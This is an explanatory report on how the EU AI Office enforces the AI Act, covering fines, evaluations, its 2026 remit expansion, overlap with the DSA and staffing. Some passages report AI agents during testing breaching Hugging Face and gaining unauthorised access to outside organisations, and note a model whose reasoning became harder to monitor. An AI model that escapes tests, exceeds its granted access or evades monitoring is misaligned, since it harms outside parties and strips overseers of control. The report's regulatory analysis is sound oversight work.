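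## How does an EU case move from a first question to a fine?

A case against the provider of a general-purpose model normally starts with a written request for information. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the AI Office can test the model, ask the provider to make changes, and open formal proceedings that may end in a fine. As far as is publicly known, no case had gone beyond the request for information by 6 December 2026.

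The main powers come from Articles 91, 92, 93 and 101 of the AI Act. The working rules are in Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which the European Commission adopted in July 2026. The Commission can skip several of the steps on the way to a fine:

| Step | Legal basis | Needed before a fine? |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Article 91 | No |
| Evaluation of the model | Article 92 | No |
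| Request for measures | Article 93 | No |
| Opening of proceedings | Implementing regulation | Probably |
| Preliminary findings | Article 101 | Yes |
| Chance for the provider to reply | Article 101 and implementing regulation | Yes |

### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission can ask a provider for documents the provider must already keep, such as its technical documentation, and for any other information needed to check compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the deadline, and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

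The AI Office can talk to the company first, in what the Act calls a "structured dialogue". This can save both sides time. If officials learn that a company keeps its test results in a particular internal report, they can ask for that report instead of everything the company has on testing.

In its guidelines, the Commission promises more trust to companies that sign the code of practice and warns other providers to expect more of these requests, and more detailed ones (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed.

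### Evaluations

Article 92 allows the Commission to evaluate a model if the provider's information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Office must consult the AI Board first.

The Commission can ask for as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can also ask for access through an API, the interface that ordinary business customers use to send prompts and receive the model's output. If a model refuses to help break into a computer network, evaluators who have only the API cannot easily tell whether it lacks the skill or is only refusing to use it. With access to the weights, they could train the model to stop refusing and repeat the test.

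The Commission can also set a minimum connection speed, since a test that needs 10,000 attempts is impractical on a slow connection. It can make the provider disable any logging that would record the evaluators' work and reveal their questions, as far as necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. But logs help a company notice theft, so disabling them while outsiders have access to the weights creates a security risk. A provider could reasonably ask for other protections in return, such as having the evaluators work on its premises.

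The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. To judge their independence, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract does not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban would be hard to apply, because many people who can evaluate frontier models have recently done so for the companies that make them. A provider that doubts an expert's independence can send the Commission its reasons but cannot veto the appointment.

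### Requested measures and emergencies

Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and well-supported concerns. All of these are called "requests" in the Act, but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

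A provider can also offer commitments, such as testing its agents only on machines with no internet connection. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no further reason to act. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, in which companies often settle an investigation by offering to change their behaviour. A settlement is quicker than a full case, but it produces no ruling on what the law requires, so other companies learn less from it. Christoph also warns that if the first dialogues end in vague assurances, providers will conclude that the Office wants to avoid confrontation.

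In an emergency, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence, at first sight, points to a breach of the Act. It therefore could not use these measures against a dangerous model whose provider had followed every rule. Article 101 of the Act does not mention interim measures, so a company might argue in court that the implementing regulation goes further than the Act allows.

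### Formal proceedings

When the Commission opens proceedings, it is formally considering a fine. It can already request information and test models, so opening proceedings gives it no new investigative powers. The implementing regulation sets no deadline for finishing the case.

If the Commission believes it can prove an infringement, it sends the provider its preliminary findings. The provider has at least 21 days to respond and can ask for more time. Its response can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes of evidence, and the Commission can disregard anything that arrives late. The regulation provides only for written observations, whereas companies in EU competition cases can also ask for an oral hearing.

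Three weeks gives a company little time to dispute a finding about what its model can do. If the finding rests on a test, the company will probably want its own specialists to repeat it on the same version of the model. The case team's records of how it ran the test would help, but the company cannot see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive.

The company and its outside advisers see different parts of the file. The company receives the documents that the preliminary findings mention, with business secrets and other confidential information blacked out. Its outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally see the rest of the file in full, apart from the authorities' internal documents. The company must give the Commission their names in advance, and they cannot pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the company or a competitor during the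 investigation or the following three years, the Commission has to be told promptly. This arrangement could help protect the AI Office's private test questions, because the outside experts could check them without showing them to the company's engineers.

The Commission closes the proceedings by a formal decision if it finds no grounds for a fine. If the case began with a complaint from a firm that builds on the provider's model, that firm can comment before the decision. The Commission can later reopen the case, for instance if the provider breaks a binding commitment or turns out to have given misleading information, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly.

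The Commission has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the five years, up to a maximum of ten. If a provider's infringement ended on 1 July 2026, the Commission would have until July 2031 to fine the provider, but a request for information in October 2026 would move the deadline to October 2031. Further steps could extend it to July 2036 at the latest, unless a court case suspended the time limit. Once a fine is final, the Commission has five years to collect it.

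### How large a fine can be

The European Commission's *Article 101* gives four grounds for fining a provider:

- breaking the Act's rules on general-purpose models
- ignoring a request for information, or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers
- failing to carry out a requested measure
- failing to give access to a model for an evaluation

The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. If an AI agent breaks into another company's network, for example, the Commission does not have to prove that the provider wanted this to happen. It could argue that the provider negligently failed in its duty to assess and reduce the risk.

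The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could therefore be fined up to €1.2 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3 percent is only €3 million, so the maximum is €15 million, or 15 percent of its turnover. The maximum is a much larger share of turnover for small companies, although the Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate.

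The same maximum fine applies to all four grounds. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for companies that ignore information requests or refuse access, but the official text does not include it. The difference matters because a lower maximum for withholding evidence could tempt a company to hide a serious infringement and pay the smaller fine.

When setting a fine, the Commission considers how serious the infringement was and how long it lasted. It must also consider any commitments the provider has made, including under the code of practice, so signing the code might reduce a fine.

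Cases under the Digital Services Act suggest how long an AI case might take. Christoph recounts that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's main duties taking effect for the largest platforms in August 2023, but that none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening the case. At the same speed, an AI case opened in January 2027 would end in early 2029. By then the company would probably have replaced the model several times, so binding commitments or interim measures may do more than a fine to reduce the risk from a particular model.

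### Models from before August 2025

The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm Steptoe. However, Article 111 of the Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the duties applied. The Commission therefore cannot yet fine a provider for missing technical documentation if, for example, the model first went on the market in March 2025.

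In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission says it does not expect a provider to retrain an old model to meet the 2027 deadline, or to reconstruct details of the model's training data if that would be impossible or disproportionately difficult.

The dividing line may be hard to apply. The guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as the same model. A company that releases a new version built on a base from early 2025 could therefore try to claim the extra time for it.

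### The first requests

The Commission first used its powers in the requests of 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision before then as very cooperative. By the time of the requests, the AI Office expected companies to have worked out which rules applied to them, drafted the necessary documents, and either signed the code of practice or found another way to comply. Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their stricter duties.

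According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. She did not name the companies.

The requests are titled "Simple request for information", which resembles a term in EU competition law. Under that law, a company that receives a "simple request" can be fined for a misleading answer but not for staying silent. Article 101 makes no such distinction, so a model provider that ignored one of the August requests would apparently risk a fine.

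In October, the Commission sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about two safety incidents that summer, as dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. During testing, OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had already looked at documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient.

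Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises what the Commission wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been
- where they had affected the EU
- how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices
- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor

The last question may partly concern OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Martino Lena notes that OpenAI reported in its safety document that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor reliably. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard.

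On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing to take the next step, formal proceedings, against OpenAI and Anthropic and could do so that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

### Does the Act cover tests before release?

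The Hugging Face breach could become the first test of how far the Act applies inside a company's laboratory. An AI agent that escapes from a test and hacks another company fits two of the Commission's examples of systemic risk, loss of control and cyberattacks. But Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act applies.

The main difficulty is Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development on a model from the Act until its provider places the model on the market. If OpenAI had not yet released the models involved, it could argue that the Act did not apply to the test, regardless of the damage it caused.

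The Commission has a good reply in Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the "development" of a model as well as from its release and use. The word "development" would have little effect if the Act covered nothing before release. The Commission's guidelines also count a model's life from the start of its main training run. If OpenAI had already released an earlier version from the same run, the Commission could argue that the model was on the market and that the exclusion no longer applied.

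Another, weaker argument is that the models' attack on Hugging Face's systems counted as "testing in real world conditions", which the exclusion does not cover. The Act uses this phrase for planned trials of an AI system outside the laboratory, and OpenAI presumably did not plan for its models to attack another company.

The Commission may be able to treat the break-in as evidence that OpenAI had not properly assessed or reduced the risks of its models, rather than as the infringement itself. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be strongest if the same weaknesses affected models that OpenAI had already released, because the exclusion clearly does not cover those.

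Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. That might also make it harder for the company to argue later that the Act did not apply, although a company can send a notification as a precaution without accepting that the Act requires it.

The date of the breach could cause a separate problem. OpenAI's duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until 2 August 2026, after the breach. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct that had ended by then. Poor risk assessment or security that continued after that date would be easier to penalise, which is one reason the Commission's question about later changes in safety practices matters.

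If a court accepted the broad reading of the exclusion, the AI Office could do little about a dangerous model until its developer released it. AI agents can cause harm outside the company while it is still testing them. Waiting until release would be sensible for most other products, because a faulty product in a laboratory does not threaten the public.

### Relying on the companies' word

Much of the evidence in a case comes from the provider under investigation, which writes the documentation, runs most of the tests and reports its own incidents. The fine for misleading answers gives the provider a reason to be accurate only if the AI Office has a realistic chance of noticing such answers.

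Three civil society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, made this criticism in an open letter to EU leaders, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell. According to Uuk, the signatories argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should be able to verify claims about matters such as training compute and test results. They also want the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

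The Commission already has the legal powers to do much of this. For example, it could ask for records from the data centre where a company trained a model and compare them with the compute the company declared. It could also repeat a sample of the company's safety tests. A shortage of people and equipment is more likely to limit the Commission than a gap in the law.

Verification would still leave companies free to choose their own criteria. Martino Lena gives the example of OpenAI, which counted refusals as successes when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. It assumed the model was able but unwilling to do those tasks. Suppose a model completes 20 out of 100 hacking tasks, refuses 30 and fails the other 50. Under OpenAI's method, it scores 50 percent, while a company that counted refusals as failures would report 20 percent for the same model. OpenAI's choice is the more cautious one, and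 the company disclosed it. But an official comparing reports from companies that count refusals differently could easily be misled.

Martino Lena proposes a public classification that would require providers to state and explain each such choice. The Office could add this requirement to the next version of the code of practice. It would make companies' results much easier to compare, although it would not catch a company that lied.

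In October 2026 Hungary's government published an informal paper suggesting a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts, who could join companies' work while a model is still being developed and tested. The team could assess risks and, if necessary, slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous, according to Bede (2026), in *Tanács Zoltán*. On 1 December Zoltán Tanács, the Hungarian minister for science and technology, said that voluntary promises from companies were not enough. He noted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had recently made similar proposals for involving independent experts.

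Experts inside a company could see failed tests and internal disagreements that never appear in written reports. They might also have learned of the Hugging Face breach much sooner. But a power to halt development before release would go beyond Article 93 and conflict with the Act's exclusion for research, so the EU would probably have to change the law. Most leading developers are in the United States, where EU officials could not enter a company's offices without permission.

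A more modest version might be possible under the current Act. During a structured dialogue, a provider could offer to host EU experts as a way of reducing a systemic risk, and the Commission could make that offer binding. The experts would have no power to stop a project, but the Commission could reopen the case if the provider denied them access.

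## How did the AI Office's remit grow in 2026, and what stays with others?

The AI Act originally had the AI Office supervise general-purpose models, and left most of the AI systems built on them to national authorities. In July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI made the Office the only supervisor for systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and for systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities still supervise the rest, including most AI in banks, courts and regulated products such as medical devices.

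### The original division

*Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the original design as a hybrid. The Commission alone enforced the rules on models. For AI systems, each of the 27 member states had to name a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on the market and can demand documents, evaluate systems and impose fines. Each country also needed a notifying authority, which approves the organisations that assess some high-risk systems before they go on sale.

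This division was awkward because it is hard to investigate a model and a system separately. If a chatbot gave a teenager dangerous advice, the cause might be the model's training, a missing filter in the chatbot, or both. The original Article 75 dealt with such overlaps in three ways:

- If the same provider had developed the model and the system, the AI Office could supervise the system too, with the powers of a market surveillance authority.
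- If a national authority suspected that a general-purpose system with high-risk uses broke the rules, it had to work with the Office on the evaluation.
- If a national authority could not finish an investigation because it lacked information about the model, it could ask the Office to obtain it.

The Omnibus rewrote the rule on systems and models from the same provider and kept the other two rules. The old rule gave the Office power over such systems without stating that national authorities lost theirs, so several authorities could have opened cases about the same chatbot. It also referred to a single provider, so a corporate group might have argued that the rule did not apply if one subsidiary had developed the model and another the chatbot.

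### What the Office gained

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out a new Article 75, which makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for systems covered by either of two rules.

The same-company rule covers a system built on a general-purpose model if one provider, or providers in the same corporate group, developed both. The platform rule covers any AI system that is, or is integrated into, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who developed the model. The Commission has designated these services under the Digital Services Act (DSA) because they reach at least 45 million users a month in the EU.

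The same-company rule has several exceptions, which leave these systems with national authorities:

- systems related to products under the EU's product laws, such as medical devices, toys and machinery
- safety systems in critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids
- systems provided by police forces and border authorities
- systems provided by banks and other financial institutions, where a national financial supervisor is responsible
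- systems that help courts to research or apply the law

The exception for courts comes from an item in the Act's list of high-risk uses that also covers systems meant to influence elections. The Omnibus excludes only the part about justice, so the Office would supervise an AI company's own tool for influencing voters.

The platform rule has none of these exceptions, so the Office would appear to supervise a credit tool that a licensed lender built into a very large online marketplace, while the national financial supervisor would oversee the same tool on the lender's own website. The legislators may not have intended this, and a court could read the exceptions more broadly.

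Both rules apply to providers. A deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, comes under the Office only if it is also the provider or belongs to the same group as the provider. An employer that uses ChatGPT to sort job applications therefore still answers to its national authority.

The Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over these systems, and the Omnibus sets out how it may use some of them. Its officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. If the company obstructs the officials, the national authority must help them, with the police if necessary. The Office can also order a company to keep data and explain how its system works.

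The Act's rules on models include no comparable power to enter premises, so the Office can now inspect a company's offices over its chatbot but not over the model inside it. Officials inspecting the offices over a chatbot might well find documents about the model. The Omnibus allows them to use what they collect only "for the purpose of this Regulation", but the rules on models are in the same regulation, so the Office could argue that it may use the documents in a case about the model. The company would probably object that the Office had avoided the limits on its powers over models.

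The rules on requests for information also differ between systems and models. A company need not answer a "simple request" about a system, although the Office can fine it for a misleading reply. It must answer if the Office makes the request by formal decision. The exemption for simple requests does not cover models, so it did not apply to the requests of August 2026.

The largest fines are higher for systems than for models. A company that breaks one of the Act's bans can be fined up to 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, compared with 3 percent for breaking the model rules. The Office can also impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of a company's average daily turnover, for example to make it submit to an inspection. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum is €5 million a day.

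The Office has also taken over some routine work from national authorities. Providers of high-risk systems in its remit must report serious incidents to the Office, which then informs the authority in the provider's home country. The Office is responsible for the checks required before some high-risk systems (currently certain biometric ones) go on sale, although approved outside organisations will carry out those checks. It may also set up an EU-level "regulatory sandbox", in which companies can test new systems under supervision.

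For now, the Office can enforce only some of the Act's rules on these systems. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit until 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products until 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the Office will mostly enforce the Act's bans and its transparency rules, such as the duty to mark AI-generated images and text. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty.

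### How governments changed the proposal

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. According to Marcelin, the proposal already included the same-company rule and the platform rule. National governments then negotiated their position in the Council of the EU, under Cyprus's presidency. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* describes their aim as balancing European autonomy and national safeguards.

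In Cyprus's first draft, the AI Office had to open proceedings whenever it reasonably suspected an infringement. The second draft made this optional. It also let companies ignore simple requests, but gave the Office inspection powers similar to those in competition law. All of these changes are in the final regulation.

The second draft's discretion to open cases arguably helps the Office, though Agence Europe presented the draft as a limit on it. A small office that had to pursue every reasonable suspicion would soon have no investigators left for the most serious cases. The change mainly hurts those who want to make the Office act, such as a national authority with evidence against a chatbot it no longer supervises.

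The final text covers companies in the same group, not only a single provider. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that they wanted the supervision of models and systems to be more coherent, but that national authorities should keep some areas, particularly those with specialised supervision.

Negotiators agreed on the text in May 2026. Parliament adopted it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote covered the whole package, including the delay to the high-risk rules, so it is weak evidence of how much support central supervision had.

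The Council approved the Omnibus on 29 June. It entered into force on 27 July, as the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports. Six days later, on 2 August, most of the AI Act began to apply, including the supervision of AI systems. Without the Omnibus, the high-risk duties would have started that day too.

### Is central supervision better?

The best argument for the same-company rule is that investigating a chatbot often requires the same evidence as investigating its model. If a chatbot helps users write malware, investigators need to know how the company trained the model, what its tests showed and which filters it added. A single authority can request all of this at once. It can also use what it knows about the model when ordering changes to the chatbot, whereas a national authority might demand a filter that users could easily get around.

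Experience with data protection law also favours central supervision. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), national authorities handle cases against large technology companies and must cooperate when a case crosses borders. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, notes that this has led to delays and inconsistent decisions. The AI Act could have made the problem worse, because each country may appoint several market surveillance authorities and most cases about a popular chatbot would affect every member state.

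National authorities have advantages too. A financial supervisor knows how banks lend, and a local authority is more likely to notice that a chatbot gives bad answers in Latvian or misdescribes a national benefit. The exceptions keep much of the specialist knowledge in use, but less of the local knowledge, because the Office now supervises the most widely used chatbots in every language.

Exclusive power also creates a risk, because if the Office decides not to investigate a system in its remit, no national authority can apply the AI Act to the provider instead. A national authority can ask the Office to act, but the Office can refuse. Under the old rule, a determined national authority might have tried to open its own case.

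The arguments for central supervision are weaker for the platform rule. Supervising an AI tool that translates listings on a very large marketplace may require no knowledge of frontier models. The main reason to supervise such a tool centrally is that the Commission already enforces the DSA against the same company.

### Four examples

The table shows who supervises the provider of four typical products under the AI Act.

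| Product | Supervisor of the provider | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company's chatbot, built on its own model | AI Office | Same-company rule |
| A start-up's legal assistant, built on another company's model | National market surveillance authority | Neither rule applies |
| A bank's own tool for credit decisions | National financial supervisor | Exception for financial institutions |
| A platform's own assistant, built into a very large social network | AI Office | Platform rule |

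A French authority supervises the start-up's legal assistant, while the Office still supervises the model it runs on. If the authority found that the assistant invented court rulings, it could order the start-up to fix the product. If the authority could not get the information it needed about the model, it could ask the Office for help.

The start-up could also move into the Office's remit without changing what its product does. If it retrained the model heavily enough to pass the one-third threshold in the Commission's guidelines, it would normally count as a model provider, and the same-company rule would apply. The rule would also apply if the model's developer bought the start-up. The new articles do not specify what happens to a national investigation already under way.

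Two competitors with almost identical products can therefore have different supervisors. This is a weakness, since a national authority might fine one quickly while the other waited for the Commission. Any rule based on ownership would have the same problem, but ownership is easier to establish than how much a product's behaviour depends on the model.

For credit decisions, the exception covers systems that a financial institution provides. If an AI company instead built a credit tool on its own model and sold it to banks, the Office would supervise the AI company, and the national financial supervisor would check how the banks used it. The police exception probably works the same way.

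For the platform assistant, it is hard to decide what counts as part of the platform. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking functions, not its messaging. If an assistant appeared only in private messages and ran on another company's model, its provider could argue that neither rule applied and that a national authority was responsible.

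The rules also produce an odd result when a platform buys an assistant from an unrelated company. The supplier is the provider, so the Office supervises it. The platform is only a deployer, so under the AI Act a national authority checks how it uses the assistant, while the Commission supervises the platform under the DSA. If the platform sold the assistant under its own name, it would normally become the provider, and the Office would supervise it.

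### The overlap with the Digital Services Act

ChatGPT now falls under both laws. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine under the DSA (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. These include annual independent audits, access to internal data for approved researchers, and a public record of the advertisements on the service, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*.

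Under the DSA, OpenAI must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning harm from a service, such as the spread of illegal content or negative effects on elections, children and users' mental health. The AI Act uses the same term for the dangers of the most capable models. A company might therefore need two assessments of the same product, and some harms, such as large-scale manipulation, could belong in both.

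MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* summarises a study that draws a similar distinction, in which the DSA regulates the services through which information circulates and the AI Act regulates many of the systems that make those services work. This distinction is clear enough for a social network that uses AI to rank posts, but much less so for a chatbot, because the AI system is the service.

Experts disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, writes that it covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational part. Stan adds that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have given OpenAI a "safe harbour", which is protection from liability for content. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, argue that ChatGPT is partly a search engine and partly a platform.

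According to Vermeulen and Lemoine, the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and does not appear to separate its functions in the designation. OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of its search function in the EU, but many other people use the chatbot without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine suggest that OpenAI may still have to assess the chat function as a system related to search. This seems sensible because the same model writes the answer whether or not it has searched the web.

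The dispute has little effect on who supervises ChatGPT under the AI Act, since OpenAI develops both the chatbot and its models. It would matter more for a company that built an AI search engine on other companies' models. A national authority would supervise that product until it reached 45 million monthly users and the Commission designated it. The AI Office would then take over. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Facing Dual Regulatory Regimes Under New EU Designation* notes that a business does not acquire ChatGPT's designated status by building on it.

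The platform rule also helps close a gap that the Grok scandal exposed. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) argued in April that the DSA let the Commission act against X for integrating Grok, but not necessarily against Grok itself. A Commission source made a similar distinction in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*, saying the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if it had been part of a social network. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can now apply the AI Act directly to Grok, at least as it operates inside X.

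The preamble to the Omnibus gives some guidance on applying the AI Act and the Digital Services Act (DSA) together. For an AI system in a very large platform or search engine, officials should start with the risk assessment, safety measures and audit that the DSA requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards. The Commission's DSA officials can ask the Office for its opinion, and the two should exchange views regularly. If one has already fined a company for the same conduct, the other must take that fine into account.

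Sharing evidence is harder because, according to the preamble, officials can use information from a case under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit showed that ChatGPT's protections for children often fail, the AI Office could discuss the problem with its DSA colleagues, who also work in DG CNECT, but without OpenAI's consent it would have to obtain the evidence again using its own powers. This protects companies from having documents they hand over for one purpose used for another. It also means enforcement takes longer, and a company under investigation has little reason to consent.

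interface's *Interplays and Overlaps in EU Tech Regulation*, a research programme at a European think tank, includes the overlap between these laws among its questions. The think tank warns that large technology companies often use such overlaps as an excuse for not complying. A clear agreement between the Office and the DSA officials about who leads on which problem would make that excuse less convincing.

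### Missing national authorities

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name their authorities and a single point of contact for AI matters. By March 2026, the Commission had listed contact points for only eight of the 27 countries, according to Marcelin. More countries may have named theirs since, but the legislators cited the delay as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

In a country without a working authority, nobody can properly supervise the start-up's legal assistant from the earlier example. The lack of a working authority was already a problem before the Omnibus, because the Act's bans have applied since February 2025.

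The AI Office is also weaker when countries lack national authorities, even though central supervision leaves those authorities with fewer cases to handle. A national authority must send its request for an investigation through its country's single point of contact, so a country without a contact point has no formal way to make the request. The Office also relies on national authorities when it inspects premises, and must notify them before it takes a system off their market.

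### How the remit could change again

The Commission can change some parts of the AI Act through delegated acts, which update details of a law without the full legislative procedure. It can change the compute threshold for models with systemic risk, the criteria for designating models below it as systemic-risk models, and the list of high-risk uses. Raising the threshold would put fewer models under the strictest rules. Adding a high-risk use could give both the Office and national authorities more work.

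Parliament and the Council each have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this period by another three. If the Commission adopted a new threshold in January 2027, it could take effect in April, or in July if either institution extended the period. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt such acts, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them objects.

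Article 75 is not among the provisions that the Commission can change in this way, so the EU would need another law to move a group of systems between national authorities and the AI Office. Passing one can be fairly quick. The Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, though the August deadline put unusual pressure on the negotiators.

Article 112 of the Act also requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the bans and the list of high-risk uses. By 2 August 2028, the Commission must evaluate whether the AI Office has enough powers and whether to expand its enforcement role and resources. The high-risk rules for uses such as hiring will have applied for only eight months by then, so the Commission may have few finished cases to draw on.

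The Commission must write a wider review by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The review must cover how the EU organises enforcement and whether a separate EU agency is needed, so the Commission will have to assess whether another body should take over some of its own powers.

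## Does the AI Office have enough staff and expertise?

The AI Office had more than 140 staff by mid-2026, about 40 of them in the safety unit. It has attracted some strong specialists, but it probably has too few people to examine every leading model closely while also running several formal cases. Contractors and outside experts can do much of the testing, but they cannot make the decisions, and the Office needs skilled staff of its own to judge their work.

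### How many people work there?

In February 2024, Euronews reported that the Commission expected to need about 100 people for the AI Office, 20 of them transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. Several governments, including those of Denmark, Finland and Sweden, asked how the Commission would redistribute its funds to pay for this. The Commission replied that it was not counting on extra money from the EU's 2021–2027 budget.

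By May the plan had grown to more than 140 posts, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Since about 80 of those posts were still empty, the Office probably started with about 60 people. It took roughly two years to reach 140.

Most later figures cover the whole Office, including the units that fund robotics research and encourage businesses to use AI. Voss (2024), a German member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the AI Act, wrote in *Getting serious about AI rules* that only about 30 of the Office's 85 staff were working on the Act itself. According to data.europa.eu's *The European AI Office*, the team had more than 100 experts a year after the launch.

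Two 2026 reports cover only the AI Office's safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave the unit's size a few days before the Office's new powers began. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cited a slightly higher figure from the New York Times.

| Date | Whole Office | Safety unit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | About 85 | Not given | Voss |
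| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | Not given | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Not given | Transformer |
| May 2026 | More than 125 | Not given | European Commission |
| Mid-2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 | Agence Europe |
| Late July 2026 | Not given | 36 | Stan |
| Late September 2026 | Not given | About 40 | Uuk |

The Commission's website probably still showed an old number in May 2026. Commissioner Virkkunen gave the figures of more than 140 and over 40 in a written answer to a Polish member of the European Parliament.

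The gap between 36 and "over 40" is harder to explain. The lower figure might leave out trainees, administrative staff or experts on loan from national governments, or a few people might have left. The difference is too small to show whether the unit was growing or shrinking.

The figure of 36 also leaves out the Office's other enforcement unit, the compliance unit, although AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on a Czech community site, presents the 36 as the entire enforcement staff. The Commission does not appear to have published the compliance unit's size. If the roughly 100 staff outside the safety unit were spread evenly over the other five units, the compliance unit would have about 20 people and the two enforcement units about 60 together. The compliance unit could easily be larger than that, because it has an unusually wide range of duties.

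### Who are the 38 additional people?

On 31 July 2026 the Associated Press reported that the Office was adding 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The story, published by ABC News as *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), did not include their unit or type of contract.

The number probably comes from the Digital Omnibus. When the European Commission proposed that law in November 2025, it estimated that the Office's new tasks would need the equivalent of 53 full-time staff. It could fill 15 of those positions by moving existing staff, leaving 38 to recruit. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported all 53 as additional staff, which overstates the number of new recruits.

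If this explanation is right, the 38 posts are new but come with new work. The Commission's estimate covered the supervision of AI systems that the Omnibus moved to the Office, and the EU-level sandbox. It did not cover the Office's existing work on general-purpose models, so the new posts would do little to reduce the safety unit's workload.

The 38 may also overlap with the roughly 40 contract jobs that the European Commission advertised in July 2026, mainly for the compliance and safety units. Those jobs start during 2027 and depend on that year's budget, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or cancel them. If they are the same posts, most of the 38 people had not started when enforcement began, but if they are separate, the Office could gain almost 80 people.

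### Why is hiring slow?

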